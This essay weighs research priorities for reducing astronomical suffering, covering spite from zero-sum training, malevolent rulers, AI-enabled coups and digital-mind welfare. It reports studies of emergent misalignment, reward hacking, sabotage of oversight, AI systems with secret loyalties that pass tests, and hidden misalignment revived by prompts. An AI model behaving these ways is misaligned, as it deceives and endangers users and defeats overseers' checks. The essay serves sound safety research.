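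Competitive training is one possible source of spite. In a constant-sum game with total C, B's payoff is C − u_A, so the utility of a spiteful A is

u_A − s(C − u_A) = (1 + s)u_A − sC.

Whatever the value of s, A ranks the outcomes in the same order as an AI whose only goal is to win. Training on such games therefore rewards both kinds of AI for the same behaviour, and the difference shows up only in other situations.

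Developers already have a reason to train models on zero-sum games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to reason better by having them play such games against themselves. This makes the question of whether such training produces spite less hypothetical, though it isn't evidence that these models became spiteful.

According to the *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), its researchers first considered how goals a model represents early in training affect its later behaviour. They then investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful more generally. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute funded the work, which CLR described as not yet published.

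The experiments on constant-sum games and spite still appear to be unpublished. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed 140 outputs on its *Research* page in November 2026, including many on how unwanted traits spread during training, but no paper on this topic. CLR's update on the first half of 2026 doesn't mention the experiments. The researchers may have found no effect, run into technical problems or moved on when staff left, so the lack of a paper isn't good evidence for or against the hypothesis.

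The closest mainstream result is about greed. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple multi-agent reinforcement learning made language models greedy in every environment tested, and that these models could exploit even leading commercial ones. A greedy model takes advantage of others when it profits from doing so, while a spiteful one accepts a loss to hurt them. To tell them apart, researchers could let a model choose between 5 for each player and 4 for itself with nothing for the other. A purely greedy model would choose the equal payoffs, but a spiteful model with s above 0.2 would choose the alternative. The moves should have neutral names because familiar labels strongly affect cooperation.

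A possible drawback of reducing spite is that misaligned competitors might offer worse deals to an aligned AI that seems less spiteful. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton made this argument in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), but still thought that reducing spite was moderately more likely to do good than harm.

### What a specialist should drop or keep

The table applies the test of substitutes and complements to each topic.

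| Topic | Effect of more outside work on specialist work | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure and collusion | Substitute | Drop |
| General tests of cooperation | Mostly a substitute | Use other people's results |
| Tools for verifying and enforcing agreements | Substitute | Drop |
| How AIs should respond to threats and make commitments | Complement | Keep |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Probably a complement | Keep and expand |
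| Spite | Depends on the task | Keep tests for spite, drop general research on training |

Specialists would add little to tools for enforcing agreements, since ARIA has more money and engineers. But those tools make it more urgent to write policies for making commitments and responding to binding threats. The larger field's simulated environments could also help specialists test these policies.

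For SPIs, the answer depends on what the new money pays for. Suppose, for illustration, that five specialists work on SPIs and the June call funds one project that adds three more researchers. If k, the good done by a given proportional increase in effort, stays the same, the marginal value of another specialist falls by 37.5%. k would have to rise by 60% to offset that fall. Reliable commitments between AIs could plausibly raise k that much, but nobody has measured the effect. Even if k doesn't rise, a topic with eight researchers is far from crowded.

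The new money could also support specialists directly. Granted AI, a grant database, reports that the call excludes routine uses of standard commitment mechanisms that don't address problems specific to AI agents. Research on SPIs seems to avoid that exclusion. A shortage of people may be a bigger obstacle than money, since the Center on Long-Term Risk says its very limited capacity is holding back its SPI work. It ran a four-week online course in August 2026 partly to recruit.

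In 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) suggested a division of labour for research on spite. It thought alignment researchers were better placed to study how a system's early goals influence its later ones, and that CLR should use their tools for questions specific to spite. But CLR's later experiments began with something close to the more general question about early goals. The original division makes even more sense now that AI safety organisations have hundreds of technical researchers. CLR should first publish what it has, including any failed experiments, so that nobody repeats them. A small team could then run the payoff test on models before and after zero-sum training.

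SPI researchers can also postpone some questions. DiGiovanni hopes to leave the less urgent ones to AI assistants, although current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs. Questions about what could prevent SPIs need human attention now, because a company could give its next model the wrong rule before AI assistants are good enough to notice the mistake.

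## Malevolent control and incidental suffering: what mainstream work covers and what it leaves

The two remaining sources of s-risk depend mostly on what powerful people want and what they are willing to ignore. A malevolent ruler would cause suffering on purpose, whereas incidental suffering only requires that nobody with power cares enough to prevent it. Work related to both has grown, though from a much smaller base than alignment research.

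### Why a ruler's character matters

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, set out the specialist case for worrying about malevolent people in power. They define malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and guilt) and sadism (enjoyment of hurting others). These traits tend to occur together. Many people have mild versions, but Althaus and Baumann call someone malevolent only if at least some of the traits are highly elevated.

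Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have taken a personal interest in torture as well as ordering mass killing. Historians may notice signs of cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, which weakens this evidence. Political instability and extremist ideologies may also explain more of the harm than personality does. But some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, adopted relatively benign policies. Althaus and Baumann conclude that a leader's personality can make a substantial difference, at least in autocracies, but they are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors such as war and extremism.

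Advanced AI could increase the harm a malevolent leader does. Such a leader is probably more willing to make threats and less interested in compromise, which makes the conflicts discussed in the previous section more likely to end badly. A reckless one might ignore warning signs while developing AI. The worst case is a sadist who gains permanent control of the world, perhaps through aligned AI and a technology that prevents death, because nobody could restrain them.

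Althaus and Baumann's main proposal is to develop measures of malevolence that are hard to cheat. Most existing measures are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever candidate can lie. A widely used checklist for psychopathy also mixes cruelty and manipulativeness with impulsiveness. The most dangerous people may be cruel but not impulsive, and so able to avoid both prison and diagnosis. One alternative is to ask a candidate's peers and former colleagues.

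Even a fairly accurate test for malevolence would be hard to use. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates for powerful posts are highly malevolent, and that a test catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16 highly malevolent candidates and 49 others, so about three-quarters of the people flagged would be false positives. A positive result might justify a closer look at someone's record, but not a ban from office.

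Few people have taken up the proposal. The EA Forum's topic page *Risks from malevolent actors* listed about three posts on malevolent traits over roughly eight months of 2024. In its own *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours rates the problem "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on this problem than on its top priorities.

### The growth of work on concentrated power

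Much more attention has gone to how AI could help a small group take power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove this constraint. A head of state might replace soldiers with AI systems that obey no one else. The head of an AI company might build systems with secret loyalties, which pass tests while serving one person. Or a few people might keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

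Forethought recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups, audit their models for secret loyalties and share capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and prevent any single person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

80,000 Hours now rates extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world. Its article *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, April 2025, updated December 2025) mentions a few dozen people working on the problem at a handful of organisations, even fewer of them full-time. A LessWrong post with the same title, by a member of EuroSafeAI, puts the full-time number at perhaps a dozen. EuroSafeAI is one of the few groups the post names in the field.

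Funding has grown too:

- The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million and led to 13 awards. Recipients include journalists who track AI companies' political influence and Formation Research, which is building a model to forecast how power structures could become permanent.
- Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year across twelve priority areas.
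- Forethought budgeted $4.1 million for about 13 staff in 2026, or $5.1 million for about 16 if it could expand. Coups are only one of its subjects, but it also offered newcomers to the field money, advice and introductions to funders.

In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), William MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into work on concentrated power, after adjusting for quality. Since AI safety organisations have roughly 1,100 staff, this ratio would imply that between 11 and 110 people work on concentrated power, a range that includes both of the headcounts above.

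MacAskill also reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. Respondents ranked nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably unrepresentative. The question was also about one extra person, so a high rank may partly reflect how few people work on an area. The survey is weak evidence of the wider community's views, but it suggests that some influential people would welcome more growth.

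### Who gains power and what they would do with it

This work is mainly about who could gain power and how to stop them. Forethought mentions atrocities and indefinite rule as possible consequences of a coup, but its safeguards are the same whether the coup leader is cruel or merely ambitious. None of Longview's twelve areas is about leaders' personalities either. That makes sense for people who regard any such coup as a disaster, but for a suffering-focused researcher, a self-interested dictator who ignores most of the universe may be far less bad than a sadist who would create victims throughout it.

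Forethought's own philosophical work supports the distinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a society under a permanent dictator could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending mainly on what the dictator wants. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change their mind.

Safeguards against coups might also work better against some people than others. Forethought suggests that leaders may only consider seizing power if they see a clear opportunity, so removing the opportunity could stop many of them. A malevolent person who has planned for years and is good at deception may be harder to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of someone gaining lasting control, with 8 percentage points from people with ordinary motives and 2 from malevolent people. If safeguards stop 60% of the first group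 and 30% of the second, the table shows the remaining risk.

| | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motives | 8% | 3.2% | 60% |
| Malevolent | 2% | 1.4% | 30% |
| **Any lasting control** | **10%** | **4.6%** | **54%** |

The chance of lasting control falls by more than half, but the chance of malevolent control falls by less than a third, so malevolent people account for 30% of the remaining risk, up from 20%. Measuring progress only by the number of coups prevented would therefore overestimate the reduction in s-risk.

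Coup prevention still makes research on malevolent traits somewhat less valuable in this example. A test that kept out a tenth of the malevolent candidates would prevent 0.2 percentage points of risk before the safeguards and 0.14 points after, a fall of 30%. But the test's value also depends on how widely it is used, and the larger field may create places to use it. AI companies that write rules about who can give orders to their most capable systems could also check the records of the people who get that authority. If the share of powerful posts with such checks rose from 5% to 10%, the test would do 40% more good overall, even with the smaller risk. The share would need to rise by about 43% to offset the effect of the safeguards.

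There is little sign so far that companies or governments plan to screen leaders for malevolence. Longview excludes partisan proposals, and any project that assessed living politicians would probably look partisan. Specialists would do better to start with posts inside AI companies, where a board can ask former colleagues about a candidate without making it an election issue.

Mainstream work also leaves open what an AI system should refuse to do for a ruler who already has power. Longview wants to fund "law-following AI" and recognises that a lawful order could still cause mass harm. Following the law gives even less protection when a dictator writes it, or when the victims are software with no legal status. Specialists could propose a narrow rule that AI systems must never create minds in order to punish or torment them, whoever gives the order. A ruler with full control could eventually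 train a model without the rule, so the rule would help most while the ruler's control was incomplete.

Some safeguards could also increase a different s-risk, conflict between AI systems. The LessWrong post suggests giving language models different allegiances so that they check one another, and Forethought recommends that militaries use several providers. Both ideas make a takeover by one person harder, but they also create more AI systems with opposed loyalties, which could threaten each other. One of the main arguments 80,000 Hours lists against working on concentrated power is that such power might reduce other AI risks. This isn't a good reason to favour dictatorship, but a specialist in conflict should review the proposed safeguards before anyone adopts them.

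Outside work on general coup prevention substitutes for specialist work. Specialists should therefore leave military procurement, surveillance law and audits for secret loyalties to the larger field, which has more money and its own strong reason to do this work well. Outside work probably complements specialist work on measures of malevolence and on limits to what AI systems will do for a cruel ruler. A specialist group could put one person on these questions, beginning with a study of whether reports from former colleagues predict cruelty better than questionnaires do. If they don't, better access to AI companies will not make screening useful.

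### How suffering could arise as a by-product

Screening for malevolence would do little about incidental suffering, because ordinary people could cause it. A company might run suffering AI systems simply because they are productive. Scientists, or an AI making plans, might simulate animals or people in enough detail that the simulations have experiences. AI could also make factory farming cheaper and more widespread, and people who settle other planets might take it with them.

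Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of AI workers around the clock, if they were as computationally efficient as human brains. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion such workers run for a year, that there is a 1% chance they are sentient, and that they would be in distress 10% of the time if they were. The expected suffering is 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 million years of distress. This would be a serious moral problem, but far from astronomical in scale. An s-risk would require far more minds, which probably means expansion into space, and the practice would have to last for a very long time.

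In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran argue that alignment could amplify today's moral blind spots and make them permanent. Most people dislike cruelty to animals but buy products from factory farms. An AI that learned its values from people's behavior, or that served their consumer preferences, could treat sentient software much as people treat farmed animals.

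### What AI welfare research covers

AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems can have interests and how people should treat them if they do. According to *Suffering Lock-in*, a secondary overview of the subject, Anthropic has hired its first AI welfare researcher, Kyle Fish, and assessed new models' welfare before deploying them. Eleos AI, a nonprofit that started in October 2024, focuses on AI wellbeing and moral patienthood, which is the status of a being whose interests matter for their own sake.

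The subject has also spread to organisations with broader aims, such as Forethought and the Swiss funder Macroscopic. 80,000 Hours lists the moral status of digital minds, like s-risks, as an "emerging priority" rather than a core problem. AI wellbeing and rights similarly ranked seventh out of nine in the summit survey. The field has gained staff and funders, but even people who think about the long-term future still tend to put other AI problems first.

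Theories of consciousness disagree about whether software can be conscious at all, so a developer could create suffering without knowing it. Much of the research has to deal with this uncertainty, and no one can sensibly protect AI systems until that work is done. A suffering-focused group has no particular advantage in this research, because it requires philosophers of mind and access to companies' models, which the larger field can provide more easily.

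### Numbers, lasting protections and animals

A welfare assessment of a new chatbot covers only that chatbot. The worst incidental suffering might occur in systems that nobody releases, such as simulations inside a research programme or small components of a larger AI. Suppose that companies assess 1% of future sentient software, that all the software would otherwise suffer equally, and that the assessments prevent 90% of the suffering in the products they cover. Total suffering would then fall by only 0.9%. Specialists could study which unreleased systems are most likely to contain many minds, and whether limits on those systems would be enforceable.

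Protections also have to last. Forethought lists the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space among the decisions that could become permanent once advanced AI exists. It suggests that major international laws on these subjects include reauthorisation clauses, which make a law expire unless governments renew it. These clauses would let later generations correct a bad law, but they could also cause a good one to lapse. If a ban on creating suffering minds needed renewal every ten years and had a 95% chance of being renewed each time, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving a century (0.95¹⁰) and a 36% chance of surviving two.

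A suffering-focused researcher might therefore want permission to run large simulations or settle a planet to expire by default, but protections against extreme suffering to stay in force unless governments repeal them. People who mainly want to keep humanity's options open may not think of this distinction, because for most purposes they would want both kinds of law to be easy to revise.

Animals get even less attention in these plans. The nine areas in the summit survey did not include them, although this reflects which options were offered, not what the 16 respondents thought. The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks that AI governance can help protect animals but is not enough alone, since people also have to decide what goals AI systems should have and learn how to control those systems. Animal advocates understand farming better than AI researchers do, but they may not be following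 the rules that governments and companies are now writing for AI. A specialist could help by telling advocates when a rule is open for comment and drafting wording that covers animals.

### The turn beyond extinction

These gaps might close without specialists if longtermists, people who care about the long-term future, keep widening their interests. Hutchinson thinks they focus on extinction much less than they did a decade ago, partly because alignment looks more promising than some expected, AI is progressing fast enough that a few people may be able to plan to control it before governments react, and American institutions seem weaker. But Hutchinson also suspects that fashion and politics explain part of the change, and doubts that actions other than preventing extinction can predictably affect the very distant future.

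MacAskill is more confident. He thinks there is less than a 1% chance that an event by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and more than a 50% chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. His second estimate is lower if the change must also be predictable.

*Beyond Existential Risk* turns this view into an equation. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid one. For an action x and a baseline b in which someone wastes the same resources, the gain in expected value is

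(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of improving futures in which no catastrophe happens. Forethought gives the example of a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% less valuable by increasing authoritarian control. If K_b is 1, the terms are +0.01 and −0.05, so the world government does more harm than good.

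This is a welcome change for suffering-focused researchers, who have long argued that survival is not all that matters. But the equation treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad. An empty universe and a permanent torture regime both count as catastrophes, and replacing one with the other changes neither P nor K. If L is the average value of the future after a catastrophe, the full gain is

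(Pₓ − P_b)(K_b − L_b) + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) + (1 − Pₓ)(Lₓ − L_b).

The last term is the benefit of making catastrophes less terrible, which is much of what s-risk researchers are trying to do.

Suppose that P is 80%, K is 50, and one in twenty catastrophes involves astronomical suffering. Those catastrophes have a value of −100 and the rest have a value of zero, so L is −5. A project that raises K by a tenth gains 0.8 × 5 = 4 units. A project that halves the share of catastrophes with astronomical suffering gains only 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 units. Someone who wants the best future on average would choose the first project. They would still approve of it if it also doubled the share of catastrophes with astronomical suffering, because the 4 units gained would outweigh the 1 unit lost.

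The comparison reverses if the worst futures are bad enough. If their value is −1,000, halving their share gains 5 units. The projects are equally good at −800, which is 16 times as bad as an average future without a catastrophe is good. People who give suffering extra weight will often accept a ratio like that, but many longtermists will not. Work on very good futures is therefore an unreliable way to prevent very bad ones, even when the people doing it reason carefully.

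Some work would help with both. Forethought wants to delay irreversible decisions, encourage moral reflection before them, and keep ideologues and potential dictators from designing permanent institutions. Each of these could reduce s-risks, and the last would benefit from research on malevolent traits.

Wealth might also help. Forethought discusses the idea that very rich people will eventually spend most of their resources on moral aims, because extra luxuries stop being worth much to them. But it notes that those aims could be mistaken, for example building endless temples to a favoured god. Building them could cause incidental suffering on a huge scale if the cheapest builders were sentient.

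MacAskill uses a related argument to explain why humans might survive an AI takeover. Sustaining all of present civilisation takes about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so an AI with even a tiny amount of concern for people could spare enough to keep some alive. This optimism doesn't carry over easily to incidental suffering. The resources needed to keep humans alive stay roughly fixed as a civilisation grows, but if software that cannot suffer needs 1% more energy, avoiding suffering means giving up 1% of everything the civilisation runs. Weak concern might not be enough to motivate that. Research into doing the same work without sentience, and with less extra energy, could therefore be valuable even if future rulers care only slightly.

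### Suffering-focused AI governance

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes to bring several of these questions into one field, which would study how the institutions, policies and norms around AI can reduce suffering as effectively as possible. The field would include animal welfare, AI welfare, war, concentrated power, alignment and public health. Researchers would choose among these topics based on importance, tractability and neglectedness.

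Researchers in the field would also review proposals others have made for different reasons, such as national security, and suggest changes where a proposal does little to prevent suffering. For example, they might suggest the asymmetric rule for reauthorisation clauses. This seems a sensible use of a small team, because writing a new treaty takes years, while adding a paragraph to somebody else's draft may take a few weeks.

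Choosing among areas is harder than the framework makes it look. Public health and farming involve a great deal of suffering that is certain and close at hand, while incidental suffering in space is speculative but potentially far larger. Two researchers who agree on every fact about AI could therefore rank the areas in opposite orders if they weigh distant and uncertain outcomes differently. A group that works on s-risks should also require that a project plausibly affects suffering on an astronomical scale or makes a protection last. Otherwise the new field could drift towards problems that many people already work on.

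In *Should suffering reducers focus on AI*, the Center for Reducing Suffering also suggests taking AI seriously without letting it dominate their work. It favours building a community around suffering-focused governance because this could be useful in many futures. A community with such a broad focus may still produce little, so the first funders should ask for a few specific changes to real policies as well as events and introductions.

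On incidental suffering, AI welfare research substitutes for specialist work on whether a given model is sentient, and specialists should stop doing that work. It complements work on very large numbers of minds and on lasting legal protections, because rules against creating suffering software are hard to write until someone can say which software might suffer. There is too little outside work on animals to say confidently whether it is a substitute or a complement, and the effect of the turn towards better futures is unclear. The Center for Reducing Suffering is better placed to take up the neglected parts than the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose staff mostly study AI models and bargaining. It could begin by drafting protections for sentient software and animals, and ask an AI welfare group to check whether anyone could detect a company breaking them.

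## Influencing the larger field instead of working directly

Much of the work suggested so far, such as drafting protections for sentient software, achieves nothing until other people act on it. A specialist group could therefore spend some of its time influencing the larger fields instead of doing more research.

### What a year of influence is worth

A rough estimate of the gain when one specialist spends a year on influence is

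gain = M × s × T × v × q.

- M is the number of people in the larger field.
- s is the share of them whose work the specialist redirects.
- T is the number of years the change lasts.
- v is how much a year of the redirected work reduces s-risks, relative to a year of specialist work.
- q is the probability that the change would not have happened anyway.

The result is in specialist-years, so influence beats direct work if the gain exceeds 1.

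Suppose the larger field has 2,000 people and the specialist redirects 0.2% of them, or four people, for one year. If their new work is worth 0.3 of a specialist's and there is a 50% chance that they would have switched anyway, the gain is 4 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6 specialist-years. The specialist would have done more good by spending the year on direct work. If the change lasts three years, the gain is 1.8 specialist-years and influencing the field is clearly better. The two options break even if the change lasts 20 months.

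It is easy to overestimate v, because the redirected people may already have been doing useful work. If that work was worth 0.1 of a specialist's, redirecting them adds only 0.2, and the three-year gain falls from 1.8 to 1.2.

A larger field makes influence more valuable only if the specialist can redirect more people. If the field doubles to 4,000 people and the specialist can still persuade only four of them, the share redirected, s, halves and the gain stays at 0.6. More generally, if s is proportional to 1 ÷ M^β, where M is the size of the field, the gain is proportional to M^(1−β). Doubling the field then raises the gain by 41% if β is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if β is 1, and reduces it if β is above 1.

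Personal persuasion probably has a β close to 1, since a specialist can have only a limited number of conversations. β could be higher if newcomers receive many competing appeals. A published method can have a much lower β because thousands of people can copy it without talking to its inventors. The case for working on tools and experiments rather than holding meetings therefore gets stronger as the field grows.

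Crowding-in can also help by making direct work less valuable. If outside effort halves the value of adding another specialist to one topic, and the specialist can redirect people to another that is still neglected, v doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The one-year gain then rises to 1.2, even though the specialist persuades no more people than before.

### Emergent misalignment and what followed

CLR has had its clearest influence on mainstream AI safety through experiments. In 2025 it collaborated with Jan Betley and others on the original paper about emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) finished language models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with insecure answers that never mentioned their security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice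 in conversations unrelated to code. Their accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness fell to 47.4%.

CLR followed this with a paper on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking also produced broad misalignment. In another study, some misalignment appeared even when the training data expressed only odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

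OpenAI researchers soon extended the original result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every subject caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model. But reward hacking on real coding tasks increased only deception and sabotage of oversight, without the broader malice.

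The OpenAI team also looked for a cause inside the model by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features, or patterns of activity, down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made a normal model malicious, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment, at least in the team's tests.

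CLR then led work on a countermeasure. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training examples that asked for the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction when they tested the model. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

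The same trick worked on emergent misalignment. Telling models that they were malicious, evil assistants greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its character in other contexts. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code didn't reduce misalignment in this way.

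Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in training its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it "the leading defence" against emergent misalignment from narrow harmful datasets. Independent tests are mostly favourable. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny gave a model 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it learned to cheat. Learning to cheat made the model more misaligned, but models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that another replication found no measurable benefit.

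Inoculation may hide some misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that models which passed the usual tests could misbehave again when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, sometimes even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when models were trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives more of the bad behaviour the closer it brings the model's internal state to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

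Mixing bad training data with good data has the same weakness. GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions even when 90% of their training examples were insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%.

### How much sooner, and how much safer

Follow-up work by OpenAI and Anthropic shows that the larger field found these results useful, but it doesn't show that the field needed CLR to get them. CLR's head start on inoculation prompting was short. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) described the same technique in *Inoculation Prompting*, which appeared on Anthropic's website on 16 October 2025, the same month as the CLR-led paper. They had tested it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, using code that cheats and maths solutions where the user's guess was always right, which could teach a model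 to agree with wrong guesses too. They credit the CLR-led paper with the name and with showing that the technique prevents emergent misalignment. Without CLR, the field might have taken a little longer to find that application.

The original discovery is harder to judge. Companies fine-tune models all the time, so somebody would probably have noticed the effect eventually, but there is no sign that another team was about to publish it. CLR was also only one of the collaborators, and the others might have finished the work without CLR.

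The leverage formula can handle such cases if T stands for how much sooner the work happened. The numbers below are guesses for illustration.

| Result | People redirected | Time gained | Chance that the gain depended on CLR | Gain if v is 0.1 | Gain if v is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 60 | 6 months | 30% | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 30 | 1 month | 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

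On these numbers, a technique that a leading company now uses was worth less than one specialist-year of influence. The CLR-led paper had seven authors, six of whom gave CLR as an affiliation, so it may well have taken more than a specialist-year of work. The paper also has value as direct research, and it probably made CLR more credible to mainstream researchers and job applicants. But a group shouldn't treat citations, or even adoption by a company, as a measure of leverage.

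The estimate is very sensitive to v, which depends on whether this research makes astronomical suffering less likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it does, which is why it studies personas, meaning bundles of traits that tend to occur together. If training on one bad habit can bring out a whole malicious persona, developers might create a cruel model by accident, and a method that prevents this could matter a great deal.

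However, mainstream tests cover only part of that concern. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions, about ten of them on health and five on power-seeking. None of their eight categories is about threats, punishment or the treatment of other AI systems. A model could do well on all 44 questions and still accept a loss to hurt a rival.

Hidden misalignment is also a bigger problem for s-risks than for everyday safety. A company's customers mostly use a model in ordinary situations, where inoculation seems to work. A confrontation between powerful AIs would be very unusual, and nobody knows whether it would trigger the misalignment. For these reasons, a v of about 0.1 seems more plausible than 0.3 for the current work.

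Specialists could raise v by writing a short set of questions about spite, sadism and punishment that is easy to add to existing tests. Writing the questions might take two months. If 60 researchers used them for a year, and this raised the value of their work from 0.1 to 0.12 of a specialist's, the gain would be 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 specialist-years. In early 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a list of concrete research ideas on AI personas, which could serve a similar purpose if outsiders take up the ideas closest to s-risks.

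### Losing specialists to the larger field

Close collaboration can also pull specialists away from s-risks. Arun Jose co-wrote the CLR-led paper on inoculation prompting, and Julian Stastny worked with CLR researchers on surrogate goals. On their 2026 paper together, both listed an affiliation with Redwood Research, a mainstream AI safety organisation, Jose through a fellowship. That paper is about preventing misalignment from reward hacking, a problem that AI companies already have strong reasons to solve.

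Suppose a specialist who moves to a mainstream group does work worth 30% as much as before, and CLR cannot replace them. The loss is 0.7 specialist-years per year, or 2.1 over three years, which would more than cancel the 1.8 gained in the earlier example. The loss is smaller if CLR can hire a replacement, or if the person who leaves persuades colleagues to take s-risks seriously. A former specialist who helps decide what a large safety team works on could easily be more valuable there than at CLR.

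The pull of mainstream AI safety can also affect researchers who stay at suffering-focused organisations. CLR's main aims for its experimental work in 2026 were to advance its research on personas and to collaborate more with the wider AI safety community. Both are reasonable, but outside collaborators will tend to prefer the questions that interest their own field. Before starting a joint project, CLR could write down which s-risk the result would affect and what it would do differently afterwards. If it can't, the project is mainstream safety research that someone else will probably do.

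### Building a field with the Cooperative AI Foundation

Suffering-focused people have also tried to influence AI research by funding a new field. The Cooperative AI Foundation got most of its early money from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker focused on s-risks whose staff had all worked for CLR or closely related organisations. The funder wanted to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. Most academics who study cooperation have more ordinary reasons, so they could join the field without accepting the funder's values.

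This has attracted far more outside support than CLR's own bargaining research. The foundation is a partner in the June 2026 call for multi-agent safety proposals, worth $10 million. It has also helped specialists directly by hosting a seminar on safe Pareto improvements and, with the Foresight Institute, funding CLR's experiments on spite.

Only a small part of the money now goes toward the original aim. The June call, for example, doesn't single out extortion. Bringing in partners usually dilutes the focus in this way, since Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences have their own reasons for funding multi-agent research. Much of the resulting work will be on failures that specialists would do best to leave to others.

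Building a field can be worthwhile even if only a small share of its work addresses suffering-focused priorities. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, so $10 million pays for 50 researcher-years. Suppose also that 5% of the money goes to work on threats, binding commitments and safe Pareto improvements, where a researcher-year is worth 0.8 specialist-years, and that a researcher-year on anything else is worth 0.02. The targeted work is then worth 2.0 specialist-years and the rest 0.95. If there is a 50% chance that the call would not have happened without the foundation, the expected gain is about 1.5 specialist-years.

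Changing how such money is divided could take much less effort than raising it. Increasing the targeted share from 5% to 15% would move five researcher-years and add 5 × (0.8 − 0.02) = 3.9 specialist-years. If a specialist spent a month helping to write the next call and had a one-in-four chance of achieving this, the expected gain would be almost a full specialist-year, and few other uses of a month look as good. However, the specialist would also need good applicants to send, because adding a topic to a call achieves nothing if nobody qualified applies.

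### Taking proposals to AI companies

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is also trying to influence AI companies. In late 2025, it planned to turn its draft policies on safe Pareto improvements into concrete requests for companies, and in February 2026 it held a workshop to discuss them. CLR says people outside the organisation told its researchers to clarify the concepts further and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. It incorporated this advice into the research agenda it published in April, then released a brief report on tests of whether models are willing to make commitments.

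None of this has yet changed how any company trains its models, but the workshop may have prevented a mistake. It showed that researchers still disagree about what a safe Pareto improvement requires. A company that acted on the first drafts could have made its models worse at bargaining, and might have discovered this only after releasing them.

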